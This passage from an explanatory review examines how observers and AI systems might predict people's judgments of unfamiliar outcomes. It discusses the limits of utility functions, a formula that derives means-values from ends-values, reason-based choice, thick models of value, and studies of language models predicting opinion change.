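A model that predicts judgments this way needs a list of the aims and beliefs that might matter. Houlihan and colleagues could write the list by hand because Split or Steal has two choices, a pot of money and a few plausible motives. They acknowledge that most real social situations are harder to reduce to such terms. If a new outcome affects something the researchers left off the list, the model's prediction will not reflect it.

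Gurney and Marsella (2026), in *The Theory of Mind Utility*, object that Bayesian theory of mind generally takes people's beliefs as given and doesn't explain how they came to hold them. They propose working out a person's beliefs from what that person has seen and heard, in what order, and how far they trust each source. In their example, Sam sees a closed bag labelled "chocolate" that contains popcorn. If she has only the label to go on, she will believe it. If a trusted friend has already told her to ignore the label because the bag contains popcorn, she will believe the friend. They cite a 2023 study in which some language models got this second version wrong by relying on the label.

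The same idea applies to Ben. Suppose the stranger notices that the shop has put the anchovies on a shelf marked "tuna" and thinks this would fool half the people who want tuna. The prior probability that Ben wants tuna and has made a mistake rises from 4% to 40%. After he takes the can, the probability of a mistake is 66%, up from 16% without the misleading sign. The stranger can reach much the same conclusion as Ben's friend without knowing anything about Ben's tastes.

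Gurney and Marsella's method proposes one account of a person's beliefs after another and scores each from 0 to 1 for how well it explains what the person did. Their example of a formula for overall confidence after several attempts is:

C = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)(1 − f₃)…

Here f₁, f₂ and so on are the scores of the accounts tried so far. If one account scores 0.8 and a rival scores 0.7, confidence is 1 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.94. Gurney and Marsella explain that a high value means the behaviour makes sense, not that the best-scoring account is the only correct one. A system that treated 0.94 as the chance that it had understood the person would be far too confident, because a rival account with different implications for a new outcome fits almost as well. Gurney and Marsella have written a working program to show that the theory is consistent, but have not yet compared its conclusions with people's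 actual beliefs.

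## Why is utility a poor tool for describing what is in someone's mind?

To predict a judgment from someone's aims and beliefs, a researcher first has to write them down. Most research on human values instead uses a utility function, which assigns a single number to each outcome. De Font-Reaulx argues that this habit has led researchers to overlook a way to predict judgments about new outcomes, because the numbers leave out why the person wants anything.

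### What a representation theorem gives

Utility functions get much of their authority from representation theorems, which show that if a person's preferences meet certain conditions, numbers can summarise those preferences. The best known is von Neumann and Morgenstern's, which deals with lotteries, meaning options whose possible outcomes have known probabilities.

Nora prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water. For the theorem to apply, she must be able to compare any two options, and she must prefer tea to water. She must also prefer any lottery with a chance of tea to the same lottery with coffee in its place. Finally, some lottery between tea and water must be exactly as good to her as coffee.

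Suppose that lottery is a 70% chance of tea and a 30% chance of water. If we give tea a utility of 1 and water a utility of 0, coffee gets 0.7. An 80% chance of tea and a 20% chance of water averages 0.8, so she should prefer it to coffee. If the theorem's conditions hold, one set of numbers will match all her preferences between lotteries in this way. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved a similar theorem that derives a person's probabilities, as well as their utilities, from their preferences.

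The numbers 60, 45 and 10 would work equally well for Nora, because coffee is still 70% of the way from water to tea. Dietrich and List (2016) point out in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* that most economists therefore consider it meaningless to say that one outcome has twice the utility of another.

Utility used to have a psychological meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), economists once largely agreed that people seek pleasure and prefer whatever gives them more of it. In the early twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and economists came to treat preferences as basic. Saying that Nora chose tea because it had a higher utility therefore no longer explains her choice, since tea has the higher utility only because she prefers it.

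Real preferences also don't always meet the conditions. The encyclopedia describes a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Someone who can't taste the difference one grain makes finds each cup as good as the next, so neighbouring cups must have the same utility. The first and last cups would then have the same utility too, but she prefers the unsweetened one.

### Two commuters with one utility function

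Even when a utility function fits perfectly, it can hide a difference that matters for prediction. Carla and Dev both prefer cycling to work to taking the bus, which involves a walk to the stop, and both prefer the bus to driving. Carla cares only about exercise and Dev cares only about cost. In this invented example, Carla's utility rises by one point for every 20 minutes of exercise, and Dev's rises by one point for every $2 he saves compared with driving:

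| Way of getting to work | Exercise | Cost | Carla's utility | Dev's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycling | 40 minutes | $1 | 2 | 2 |
| Bus | 20 minutes | $3 | 1 | 1 |
| Driving | None | $5 | 0 | 0 |
| Free door-to-door shuttle (new) | None | $0 | 0 | 2.5 |

One utility function fits both people for the three familiar options. They even agree about lotteries, since each would be as happy with the bus as with a coin toss between cycling and driving. But when their employer offers a free door-to-door shuttle, Carla ranks it equal to driving and Dev ranks it first.

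Watching them choose among the old options for another ten years would not reveal this difference. Fitting a weight to each attribute, as McFadden did for travellers in San Francisco, would not reveal it either, because every extra $2 in this table comes with 20 minutes less exercise. A model that gave exercise and cost equal importance would fit their records just as well, but it would wrongly rank the shuttle between the bus and the bicycle for both of them.

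Asking Carla why she cycles would settle the matter, and her answer would also help predict what happens when other circumstances change. If the employer began to pay for fuel and parking, Dev would start driving but Carla would keep cycling.

The two commuters' complete value functions do differ, because *V* also covers the shuttle. A utility function covering every possible outcome would therefore predict both commuters' choices correctly, but an observer has only the part each has revealed. A review of José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a related objection: if utility only measures what people choose, decision theory can't restrict their choices in novel situations. The theory can still predict some choices between familiar options, such as cycling over driving for someone who has only compared each with the bus.

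### The missing "because"

De Font-Reaulx makes the same point with the example of Miriam, who gets vaccinated because she doesn't want to catch flu. A utility function can assign high numbers to being vaccinated and to being free of flu, but it can't represent that she values the vaccination because it helps her avoid flu. Someone who had only the numbers would have no reason to expect Miriam to lose interest in the vaccine if she learned she was already immune.

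The online post *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* quotes a similar objection that the philosopher Tim van Gelder raised in 1995. He complained that utility theories don't explain what motivations make an outcome valuable to someone, or how and why its value might change. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* adds that researchers who don't know the reasons for people's preferences are unlikely to extend those preferences to new options in ways those people would endorse.

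This complaint applies less to decision theory as a whole than to a utility function by itself. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, a lottery has value only because of the outcomes it may lead to. If a researcher treats vaccination as a lottery with a small chance of flu, and going without it as a lottery with a larger chance, the model represents Miriam's reason. That reason is missing if the researcher instead lists vaccination and health as two outcomes, each with a number.

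### Mistaking value for reward

De Font-Reaulx's other complaint is about inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring what someone wants from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns which actions earn it the most reward over time. Reward measures how good a situation is in itself, while value also includes the reward the program can expect later. Inverse methods start from a person's behaviour and look for a reward function that would make that behaviour sensible.

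Researchers commonly treat this reward function as the person's utility function. But de Font-Reaulx uses "utility" to mean the total value of an outcome, including the value of everything the person expects it to lead to. Treating the two as the same can make it look as if the person enjoys something they want only as a means to an end.

Suppose a woman goes to the dentist every year. An hour in the chair is worth −5 to her, and the toothache she expects it to prevent is worth −40, so the appointment has a total value of +35 compared with staying at home. A program that mistook this total for reward would infer that she likes being at the dentist's.

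The mistake may not matter while her life stays the same, because the program will correctly predict that she keeps her appointments. Now suppose someone invents an injection that prevents tooth decay for life. The program still gives the appointment +35 and predicts that she will go. But the appointment is now worth −5 to her, so she cancels it. The program also has no basis for predicting that she will want the injection, because nothing in it links her visits to her teeth.

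This complaint applies to some uses of inverse reinforcement learning more than others. A program that models the consequences of each action could, in principle, attribute the reward to healthy teeth instead of the dental appointment. But if someone goes whenever the clinic offers a check-up, liking dentists and disliking toothache explain the behaviour equally well.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* finds the same confusion more widely. AI researchers use "reward" for what is desirable in itself, but also for a biological signal that promotes learning, for the usefulness of a step towards something else, and for a goal. The paper also points out that standard reward functions score each moment separately and add up the scores, so they can't easily represent a wish to keep a promise. Whether someone should lend a neighbour the car today may depend on what they told her last week. A utility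 function defined over whole sequences of events can represent this.

### Values that share no scale

Besides leaving out a person's reasons, utility numbers rank every pair of outcomes, even though some pairs may have no correct ranking. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may find that freedom and security matter to her in such different ways that neither choice is better. Philosophers call such values incommensurable.

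This is different from finding the two choices equally good, because then an extra $100 for moving would make her want to move. If she still can't decide after the offer, she has what the paper calls a preferential gap between the choices. No single utility function can represent this gap, because it must rate moving higher than, lower than or the same as staying, and if the ratings are the same, the extra $100 must make moving better.

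The paper cites empirical work by Cettolin and Riedl and by Nielsen and Rigotti as evidence that some people's preferences have such gaps. But a person who can't rank two outcomes may only need to think or learn more about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between gaps that a person could close in exactly one way, gaps they could close in several ways, and gaps they could never close. Someone who can't say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda might have any of these three kinds of gap.

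Researchers can represent a gap by giving each outcome a range instead of a single number. If staying is worth between 40 and 60 and moving between 45 and 65, neither is clearly better, and a bonus worth one point doesn't change that. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also proposes modelling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by each of their values separately, weighs these evaluations against each other as far as they can, and then decides. This model represents freedom and security separately until the person trades one for the other.

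### Are preferences in the mind at all?

These objections apply only if a utility function is supposed to describe someone's mind, and many economists deny that it is. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, which would remove mental states from economics. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a similar view, often called behaviourism, in their 2008 paper "The case for mindless economics". According to Moscati's *On the recent philosophy of decision theory* (2021), they hold that saying someone prefers one option to another means only that the person would choose it if given the opportunity.

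One advantage of this view is that economists don't need to know how people make up their minds. Whether people choose out of habit, on impulse or after long thought, the same mathematics can describe their choices if those choices are consistent. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, notes that researchers have applied this mathematics to rats and pigeons.

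Behaviourists can accept that Carla and Dev have different preferences, because they would make different choices about the shuttle. But Gul and Pesendorfer also want economists to test their theories only against evidence about choices. An observer who followed that rule could not use Carla's explanation of why she cycles, and would have to wait until the shuttle arrived to see what she chose.

Mentalists take the opposing view, that preferences are real states of mind. The philosopher Daniel Hausman describes preferences as total comparative evaluations, meaning judgments that compare options on everything the person considers relevant. He and others argue that choices can't define preferences because choices also depend on beliefs, as with Ben's can of anchovies.

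Moscati reports another objection, which is especially relevant to unprecedented outcomes. Several economists have pointed out that their own models rely on preferences between situations nobody can choose. In game theory, for instance, a player may prefer one result to another even though the result depends on what the other players do. People also can't choose whether an asteroid hits their city. Schipper (2009), in *How mindless is standard economics really?*, similarly argues that standard economics has content that no general choice procedure can reveal.

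Dietrich and List defend mentalism by comparing economics with other sciences. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. In the same way, what people choose and what they say can be evidence for their preferences without being the preferences themselves. Dietrich and List argue that if our best theories of behaviour need preferences, we should accept that preferences exist, as physicists accept that electrons do.

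Moscati objects that it isn't clear which theory of choice is best. Some psychologists explain choices by simple rules of thumb rather than preferences. If their theory is as good as its rivals, we can't use Dietrich and List's argument to tell whether people's minds contain preferences or only rules.

The dispute also affects whether we can distinguish an aim from a means. Economic theory doesn't settle whether people value money for itself or only for what it buys, as a post on Econlib (2006) points out. The post suggests that brain scans might help by showing whether people react to money as they do to immediate consumption.

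Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, considers mentalism preferable for describing how people behave, but thinks we can't do without the behaviourist reading when we use decision theory to work out how people should choose. Predicting someone's judgment is a descriptive task, so his account favours mentalism here. On the behaviourist reading, utility merely restates a person's preferences, so it can't explain them.

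Thoma sides with the behaviourists, but her argument also supports looking for reasons behind a ranking. She imagines drinking coffee one morning and tea the next, when she has an important meeting. A ranking of "coffee" and "tea" can't explain both choices unless her preferences have changed or she doesn't care which she drinks. Decision theorists solve this by describing the outcomes in more detail, for example as "tea on the morning of a meeting, with enough milk left". Her flatmate explains it more simply by saying that Thoma prefers the taste of coffee, but wanted to stay calm for the meeting and thought tea would help.

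Thoma argues that explanations like the flatmate's are the useful ones, and that the detailed preferences are best understood as descriptions of her choices. The flatmate could also predict that she will drink tea before a driving test, but a ranking of her past mornings would not cover that case. Whether or not the detailed preferences are in her mind, we need to know the simpler attitudes behind them to predict how she would react to something new.

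### What utility does well

Forecasting markets often doesn't require such attitudes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* criticises the assumption that people maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, but still calls it "wildly successful" as a foundation for modern economics. One commenter on *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* defended such simple models because they predict that demand falls when prices rise and that price ceilings cause shortages. Another replied that the first prediction was trivial. Moscati reports that the philosopher Don Ross argues that economics is mainly about markets, where individual quirks can be ignored.

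A new option can still make a market forecast unreliable. If 100 people rank cycling, the bus and driving as Carla and Dev do, anywhere from 0 to 100 of them could switch to the shuttle, depending on how many share Dev's reason.

Defenders of utility can reply that we could define it over the results of options like "cycling" and "the bus", instead of the options themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that whether someone prefers a load of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture. If we define utility over exercise and cost, Carla and Dev get different functions, and each function correctly predicts that person's reaction to the shuttle.

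This freedom can also be misused. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives the example of someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges. A utility function that gives one point to that exact sequence and zero to every other fits her behaviour perfectly but is useless for predicting what she will buy next. The paper also suggests that some reasons are not simple attributes. For example, to judge whether an action would be helpful, a model has to infer the other person's goal and whether the action would bring it closer.

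Psychologists who study theory of mind also use utilities. Julian Jara-Ettinger, Laura Schulz and Joshua Tenenbaum (2020) propose that people understand each other's actions using a "naive utility calculus", in which observers assume that people choose whatever gives them the greatest reward minus the cost of getting it. Suppose a child ignores a carrot within reach and climbs over a wall to get a biscuit. If the carrot is worth 2 points to her and the cost of the climb is 3, the biscuit must be worth at least 5. An observer who keeps the reward and the cost separate can also predict what she would do if the wall were higher. If the biscuit is worth 6 to her, she will take the carrot once the cost of the climb is more than 4.

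These numbers are useful because each one is attached to a reason. How much of a person's reasoning a model needs to include depends on what changes. Suppose Carla wants exercise only to keep her blood pressure down, and a new pill does the same job. Her old ranking can't predict any change, and a utility function defined over exercise still puts cycling two points ahead of driving. A model that also includes her blood pressure, and her belief that exercise lowers it, can predict that she will stop preferring cycling once she trusts the pill. It still needs numbers for how much she cares about her blood pressure and how far she trusts the pill. De Font-Reaulx's complaint is therefore a good reason to reject a bare ranking of outcomes, but not to give up numbers.

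## How can one of a person's values be worked out from others?

Carla's new pill changes her view of cycling because she wants exercise only for her blood pressure. De Font-Reaulx thinks human values are generally connected in this way, so an observer who knows some of them can calculate others. An appendix to his paper proposes a formula for the calculation.

### The formula

The value of an outcome *o* has two sources, its intrinsic value *r*(*o*) and the difference it makes to other outcomes that the person cares about, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ:

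V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + Impact(o, x₂) + … + Impact(o, xₙ)

Impact is a difference between two expected values, which are averages weighted by probability. One is the expected value of *x* or its absence if *o* happens, and the other is the same thing if *o* doesn't happen. With ¬ for "not", the formula is:

Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x | o) + V(¬x)P(¬x | o)] − [V(x)P(x | ¬o) + V(¬x)P(¬x | ¬o)]

All the probabilities come from the person's world model, which is her own beliefs about what causes what and with what probability, even if the observer is better informed.

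Suppose catching flu is worth −100 to Miriam and avoiding it is worth 0. She thinks her risk is 4% with the vaccine and 10% without, and she places no intrinsic value on being vaccinated. The expected values are −4 and −10, so vaccination is worth −4 − (−10) = +6. If she learns that she is already immune, both expected values become 0, so vaccination is worth 0. If she also dislikes needles and gives the injection an intrinsic value of −1, vaccination is worth +5 before she learns that she is immune and −1 afterwards.

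An observer can also reason in the other direction. De Font-Reaulx points out that someone who sees Miriam getting a flu shot can infer that she values being vaccinated, and from that infer that she values not having flu. People describe their own reasoning about others in similar terms. In *Theory of mind on demand*, one participant expected children to want to save money, because adults tell them it will buy what they want and "they want that independence". The participant derived the children's wish to save from their wish for independence and a belief about money. Such explanations show that people find this kind of reasoning natural, but they don't show that it produced the predictions or that the predictions were right.

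De Font-Reaulx also claims "overwhelming empirical support from cognitive neuroscience" for the idea that minds compute expected values. One study he cites is about where people look while they make simple choices. Such evidence makes it plausible that people compute values for the options in front of them, but it is much weaker evidence that they would judge a new kind of catastrophe or the sale of a family piano by the same calculation.

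### Causes and signs

The formula needs one correction to handle outcomes that are signs of something else. Suppose Miriam comes home and finds an ambulance outside her house. She thinks there is a 90% chance that someone in her family is seriously ill if an ambulance is there, and a 1% chance if not. If she values serious illness at −100, the simple formula gives the ambulance a value of −90 − (−1) = −89, even though the ambulance hasn't made anyone ill.

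The computer scientist Judea Pearl's do operator separates the two relations. To calculate P(*x* | do(*o*)), we imagine making *o* happen while leaving everything that normally causes *o* as it was. Putting an ambulance outside the house at a random moment doesn't change the chance that someone inside is already ill. The −89 therefore disappears, leaving only the good the ambulance would do by bringing help sooner. De Font-Reaulx uses the operator for imagined changes in the person's world model. For the same reason, he would replace "the probability of *x* given *o*" with the probability that *x* would happen if *o* did.

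A valuation is how Miriam would judge an outcome if she met it, and she would still be alarmed by the ambulance. The corrected formula predicts what she thinks the ambulance contributes. Predicting how she feels when she sees it requires the ordinary conditional probabilities, because her alarm is a response to what the ambulance is evidence of.

### What would have happened anyway

De Font-Reaulx compares his formula with the Bellman equation, which many reinforcement learning programs use to value a situation. The equation defines a situation's value as its immediate reward plus the expected value of the situations that follow. Programs usually give later rewards somewhat less weight.

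If a vaccine removes all risk of flu, the Bellman value of being vaccinated is 0 for Miriam, whether or not she was already immune, because she won't catch flu either way. Impact subtracts the value of what would have happened without the vaccine, so the vaccine's impact is +10 if she would otherwise have had a 10% risk of flu and 0 if she was already immune.

The contrast is smaller than it may look, because a reinforcement learning program that has to choose would also calculate the value of staying unvaccinated, which is −10 for a susceptible Miriam, and compare it with 0. Impact is the difference between those two numbers. To calculate it, though, the observer has to decide what "not *o*" means. Carla's cycling is worth two points more than driving but only one point more than taking the bus, so its Impact depends on how she thinks she would travel if she didn't cycle.

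### The scorpion again

The formula can reproduce both the confident prediction about Macron's cousin and the opposite prediction about someone who keeps scorpions. In this invented example, both people would mind a harmful sting at −200 and a bad night's sleep at −10. The keeper believes that this species is harmless:

| Effect of a scorpion in the bedroom | Ordinary householder | Keeper |
|---|---|---|
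| Harmful sting (−200) | 10% instead of about 0: −20 | 0.1% instead of about 0: −0.2 |
| Bad night's sleep (−10) | 80% instead of 10%: −7 | No change: 0 |
| Intrinsic value of having the animal there | 0 | +15 |
| Total | −27 | +14.8 |

The two totals differ by 41.8 points. The keeper's fondness for scorpions accounts for 15 of them, and the other 26.8 come from what each person expects to happen. If one person in a thousand were a keeper and everyone else resembled the householder, the population average would be −26.96. That average would be almost 42 points off for the keeper, though nearly exact for the householder.

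The breakdown also shows which new information would change each person's mind. If the keeper discovered that he had misidentified the species and that the risk of a harmful sting was 10%, his total would fall to −5. If the householder learned that the animal was harmless but she slept no better, her total would rise only to about −7.

### A chain of means and ends

None of the effects in the scorpion table causes another. But many aims do form chains, and de Font-Reaulx quotes a famous one from David Hume. A man exercises because he wants to stay healthy, and he wants to stay healthy because sickness is painful. If he is asked why he hates pain, he can give no further reason.

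De Font-Reaulx does not work through a chain, but the result follows from his formula by arithmetic. Assume that exercise surely brings health, health surely brings freedom from pain, and neither comes about otherwise. Only freedom from pain has intrinsic value, and it is worth 10. Exercise then makes a difference of 10 to the man, so its value should be 10. The table applies the formula literally, one link at a time, with a further link for running shoes that surely lead to exercise:

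| Outcome | Value if it happens | Value if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom from pain | 10 | 0 |
| Health | 10 | −10 |
| Exercise | 20 | −20 |
| Buying running shoes | 40 | −40 |

The formula counts the same difference twice. It values lacking health at −10, which is what the man can expect without health, 0, minus what he can expect with it, 10. The Impact of exercise on health is then 10 − (−10) = 20, even though the value of health is already a comparison with its absence. Each further link doubles the total again.

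The value worked out for exercise also depends on which outcomes the observer includes in the sum. Exercise affects freedom from pain as well as health, and if the observer adds that Impact too, exercise is worth 30. If the observer sets the value of lacking health to 0 by hand, exercise is worth 10 when the sum leaves out freedom from pain and 20 when it includes both outcomes.

A simple repair is to count only intrinsic values, and to count each of them once:

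V(o) = E[R | do(o)] − E[R | do(¬o)]

*R* is the total intrinsic value of everything that happens, including *o* itself, and E is its expected value given the person's own beliefs. Exercise, health and running shoes are now each worth 10 − 0 = 10. The earlier answers stay the same, at +6 for the vaccine, −27 for the householder and +14.8 for the keeper. Both the fault and the repair come from calculation, not from published findings.

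The repaired formula still assumes that intrinsic values can be added together. Someone might enjoy a holiday with either of two friends but dread a holiday with both, because the friends quarrel. In that case, *R* has to be a value for the whole course of events instead of a sum over its parts.

The influence diagram, an older notation, also separates ends from means. *Capturing mental state reasoning with influence diagrams*, by Jern and Kemp, gives the example of Alice, who wins a point if she names the colour rolled on a two-coloured die. The diagram has separate parts for the roll, for her choice and what she can see before making it, and for the points. If the die has five red sides and one blue, and she can't see the roll, naming red earns her 5/6 of a point on average and naming blue earns 1/6. If she can see the roll, she will name the colour that came up.

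Suppose the rules change and she wins by naming the other colour. Once the observer updates the points, the influence diagram predicts that she will switch, whereas an ordinary network that records only how her choices follow the rolls predicts that she will keep matching them. Jern and Kemp also asked 15 students to work out what a player could see from the player's recorded moves in a game with shapes. The students' judgments correlated at 0.95 with the influence diagram's predictions and at 0.86 with those of an ordinary network. In a second experiment, about what players valued, the corresponding correlations were 0.92 and 0. The students evidently treated players as having aims, although the experiments didn't test predictions about unfamiliar outcomes.

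### Reasons as properties

Besides using probabilities and causes, we can record why someone wants something by listing the properties they care about. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, describe each option as a bundle of properties. In any given context, a person cares about only some of these, the "motivationally salient" ones. A shopper may care whether a yoghurt is low in fat and ignore how sustainable it is. She chooses the option whose salient properties she ranks highest, and her ranking of properties stays the same even when the options are new.

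In their example, three dinner guests choose from a basket of fruit. Bonnie always takes one of the largest fruits. Pauline avoids taking the last fruit of its kind, which would be impolite, and only then considers size. William is as polite as Pauline until he smells chocolate, which makes him as greedy as Bonnie. From a basket of two small apples and one big banana, Bonnie would take the banana, while Pauline and William would each take an apple. If the host added a small chocolate-covered pear, William would take the banana too.

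If the host replaces the banana with one big dragon fruit, which none of the guests has seen before, Bonnie's options are still "big" and "small", so she should take the dragon fruit. Pauline's options are "big but impolite" and "small and polite", so she should take an apple. A record of how each guest ranks apples and bananas would not predict either choice.

Dietrich and List define three ways to make such predictions. A cautious predictor requires the new context to offer exactly the same bundles of properties as a context already observed, so it makes no prediction here if the researcher has listed "dragon fruit" as a property. A semi-courageous predictor compares only the salient properties, but still requires the surroundings to have the same listed features as before. A courageous predictor also ignores differences in the surroundings, unless past choices show that those differences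 affect what the person cares about.

They prove that the courageous predictor is right if the reasons that explain the old choices also explain the new ones and no other feature of the surroundings matters. Past choices can't guarantee that these conditions hold. For example, an observer who had never seen William near chocolate would wrongly expect him to be polite when the pear arrived.

The prediction for the free shuttle also depends heavily on which properties are chosen. If Carla cares only about minutes of exercise, the shuttle is the same as driving to her, and the record already covers everything that matters to her. The prediction is that she will keep cycling. Dev's past choices fit two descriptions. If he cares about the exact cost, a free journey is a bundle he has never faced, and none of the three predictors applies. If he cares about taking the cheapest option available,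 the shuttle replaces cycling as that option, and the prediction is that he will switch.

Dietrich and List's properties are either present or absent, and their framework doesn't separately represent how probable the person thinks an effect is. When the keeper discovers that his scorpion is dangerous, the observer has to replace "harmless" with "dangerous" and find out how he ranks the new bundle. De Font-Reaulx's formula adjusts the total automatically, but it has no natural way to represent William, whose aims change with the smell in the room.

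In *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports*, Fuławka, Hertwig and Wulff (2026) had 86 people make 20 choices between monetary lotteries and explain each in their own words. A language model searched the explanations for 47 possible reasons, such as preferring the lottery with the better worst outcome. About 95% of the time, the reasons it found implied the choice the person had made. The people wrote their explanations after choosing, so this figure measures how well the reasons fit past choices, not how well they predict new ones. The reasons varied mainly with the structure of the problem, and less from person to person. If that also holds outside lotteries, William may not be unusual, and a reason that explains someone's last choice may not apply to their next.

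### Thick models of value

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that preference rankings and plain written statements both mix values with other things, including impulses, addictions, social pressure and political slogans. They call for "thick models of value", which have rules for what a value can be and how it relates to other values, but don't dictate which values people should hold. They compare these rules to a grammar, which constrains how people form sentences but not what they say.

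A value can be represented as a policy of attention, meaning the things a person looks at when making a choice that matters to them. Klingefjord and colleagues collected such policies through interviews conducted by a language model. They asked people, for instance, how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The interviews were meant to identify the considerations that each participant thinks the adviser should attend to. A preference ranking would record only which advice the participant favoured, and a written statement might be no more than "pro-life" or "pro-choice".

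A thick model predicts what a person would look at when judging a new option. Edelman and colleagues describe a user who asks about health and turns out to mean vitality and joy, not the longest possible life. Suppose a new drug adds five years of life but leaves people permanently tired. A system with a thick model of this user would predict that she would turn it down, even though she has never expressed a view on such a drug. The model would be less useful if the drug made her only slightly tired, because a description of what she attends to doesn't include how much tiredness she would accept for five more years.

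Thick models can represent a kind of reason that de Font-Reaulx's formula misses, in which one thing is part of another or expresses it, but doesn't cause it. Edelman and colleagues point out that someone may value family as part of a flourishing life, and that applause is how an audience expresses appreciation. Applying the do operator to clapping might show no effect on appreciation, because the clapping already is the appreciation.

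These models are also designed to filter out tastes, cravings and the effects of social pressure, all of which are part of a person's *V*. This may make them better for deciding what an assistant should help her with, but worse for predicting her reaction. One aim of the approach is to apply values reliably in novel situations, but Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few existing implementations.

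### How much the known values settle

Whatever the notation, someone still has to find out what the person values for its own sake. Even a complete account of the householder's aims and beliefs would not yield the keeper's +15. The formula also can't give the value of anything new in itself and not just in its effects, such as an unfamiliar taste or a new kind of music. It can show that a new fruit is healthy and cheap, but not whether Miriam will like it.

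How much of *V* can be worked out this way depends on how many intrinsic values people have. If almost everything people want serves a few basic ends, an observer who knew those ends could work out most of *V*. But if someone values both a goal for Liverpool and the survival of the tiger for their own sake, the observer has to learn each value separately. De Font-Reaulx doesn't list the basic ends. His argument shows that values are more orderly than they look, but not how much of *V* that order covers.

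Even slightly mistaking a means for an end can also do a lot of damage. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a simple example in which a slight confusion of the two makes a system serve a person's true aims badly. If a system gave Miriam's vaccination even one point of intrinsic value, it would keep arranging vaccinations for her after she became immune.

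Several sets of ends and beliefs can also produce the same known values. Each row in this table gives a different reason for Miriam's +6:

| What Miriam minds | What she thinks the vaccine does | Value of the vaccine | Value of catching flu while alone on holiday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having flu (−100) | Cuts her risk from 10% to 4% | +6 | −100 |
| Having flu (−50) | Cuts her risk from 16% to 4% | +6 | −50 |
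| Infecting her father (−200) | Cuts his risk from 5% to 2% | +6 | 0 |

An observer who knew only that Miriam values the vaccine at +6 could not tell which of these accounts is right. Asking her why she wants it would probably separate the last row from the other two. To separate the first two, the observer would also need to ask how large she thinks the risk is. Behaviour is ambiguous in the same way, and the remedies are similar.

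Small mistakes also accumulate along a chain. Suppose a person thinks each link in a chain has an 80% chance of holding, and an observer assumes the person thinks it is 90%. If the end is worth 10, a means one link away is worth 8 to the person, but the observer predicts 9. A means five links away is worth 3.3, but the observer predicts 5.9. When good and bad effects nearly cancel out, a smaller mistake is enough to get the sign wrong. The keeper in the scorpion example stops welcoming the animal once he thinks the risk of a harmful sting is above 7.5%, so the observer has to know whether the keeper's estimate is above or below that figure.

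Reactions to catastrophes are easier to predict, because the effects on health, safety and loved ones are large, direct and all bad. An observer could misjudge each effect by half and still predict correctly that Miriam would hate an asteroid strike. The calculation is least reliable for outcomes like the sale of the piano, where the effects are indirect, some good and some bad, and depend on beliefs the sister may never have mentioned.

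### Partial implementations

No working program that uses de Font-Reaulx's formula to predict real people's valuations seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, but researchers have built some of the parts. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) used a language model to generate four beliefs that bear on a claim and the links between them. A second model scored every combination of true and false for these beliefs, and the researchers used the scores to calculate how probable each belief is given the others. The result is a small world model of the kind the formula requires, but for a simulated person. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) links residents' beliefs during a wildfire to their decisions about evacuating, but it doesn't work out one value from another.

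*Utility Engineering* (2025) comes closer to testing the structure itself, although it studies the preferences of language models. The researchers wrote 20 scenarios in which each of two starting situations could lead to either of two endings, with stated probabilities. They then checked whether a model's utilities for all four situations and endings could be derived from rewards assigned only to the endings. The fit improved as models became more capable. The same test would work on people, and would show how far the value they place on means follows from the value they place on ends.

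*Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes building a graph of one person's reasons from interviews and reusing its parts for new questions. If a resident has explained her views on housing density and on public transport, the system would combine the two to predict what she thinks of a plan for dense housing around stations. This amounts to inferring one value from others, though the paper does not call it that and reports no test of it.

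In *HugAgent*, much of the same team (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2025) measured how well language models do a related task without such a graph. They interviewed people about healthcare, surveillance cameras or zoning, and kept the data from 54 of them. In one task, models read part of an interview and inferred what the person thought, for example whether more reliable technology would make her favour cameras more. In the other, the models predicted how her opinion would shift under a hypothetical change, such as a rule that footage is kept for two days and viewed only after an incident.

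| | Current view | View after a hypothetical change |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' own answers two weeks later | 84.8% | 85.7% |
| GPT-4o, given an interview on the same topic | 74.7% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o, given the person's interview on another topic | 58.6% | 44.6% |

The top row is based on only 13 people, and a prediction about a change counted as correct if it was within one point on a five-point scale or two on a ten-point scale. GPT-4o is an old model. Still, it was much worse at predicting how a view would change than at recognising the view, and giving models more of the interview hardly improved their predictions of change. Li and colleagues attribute this to models matching statements within a topic instead of following how the person reasons. The interviewing program built a causal network of each person's reasons but used it only to choose the next question. The models that made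 the predictions received the transcript, so the experiment doesn't show whether the network would have helped.

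## What do predictions for patients who cannot speak show?

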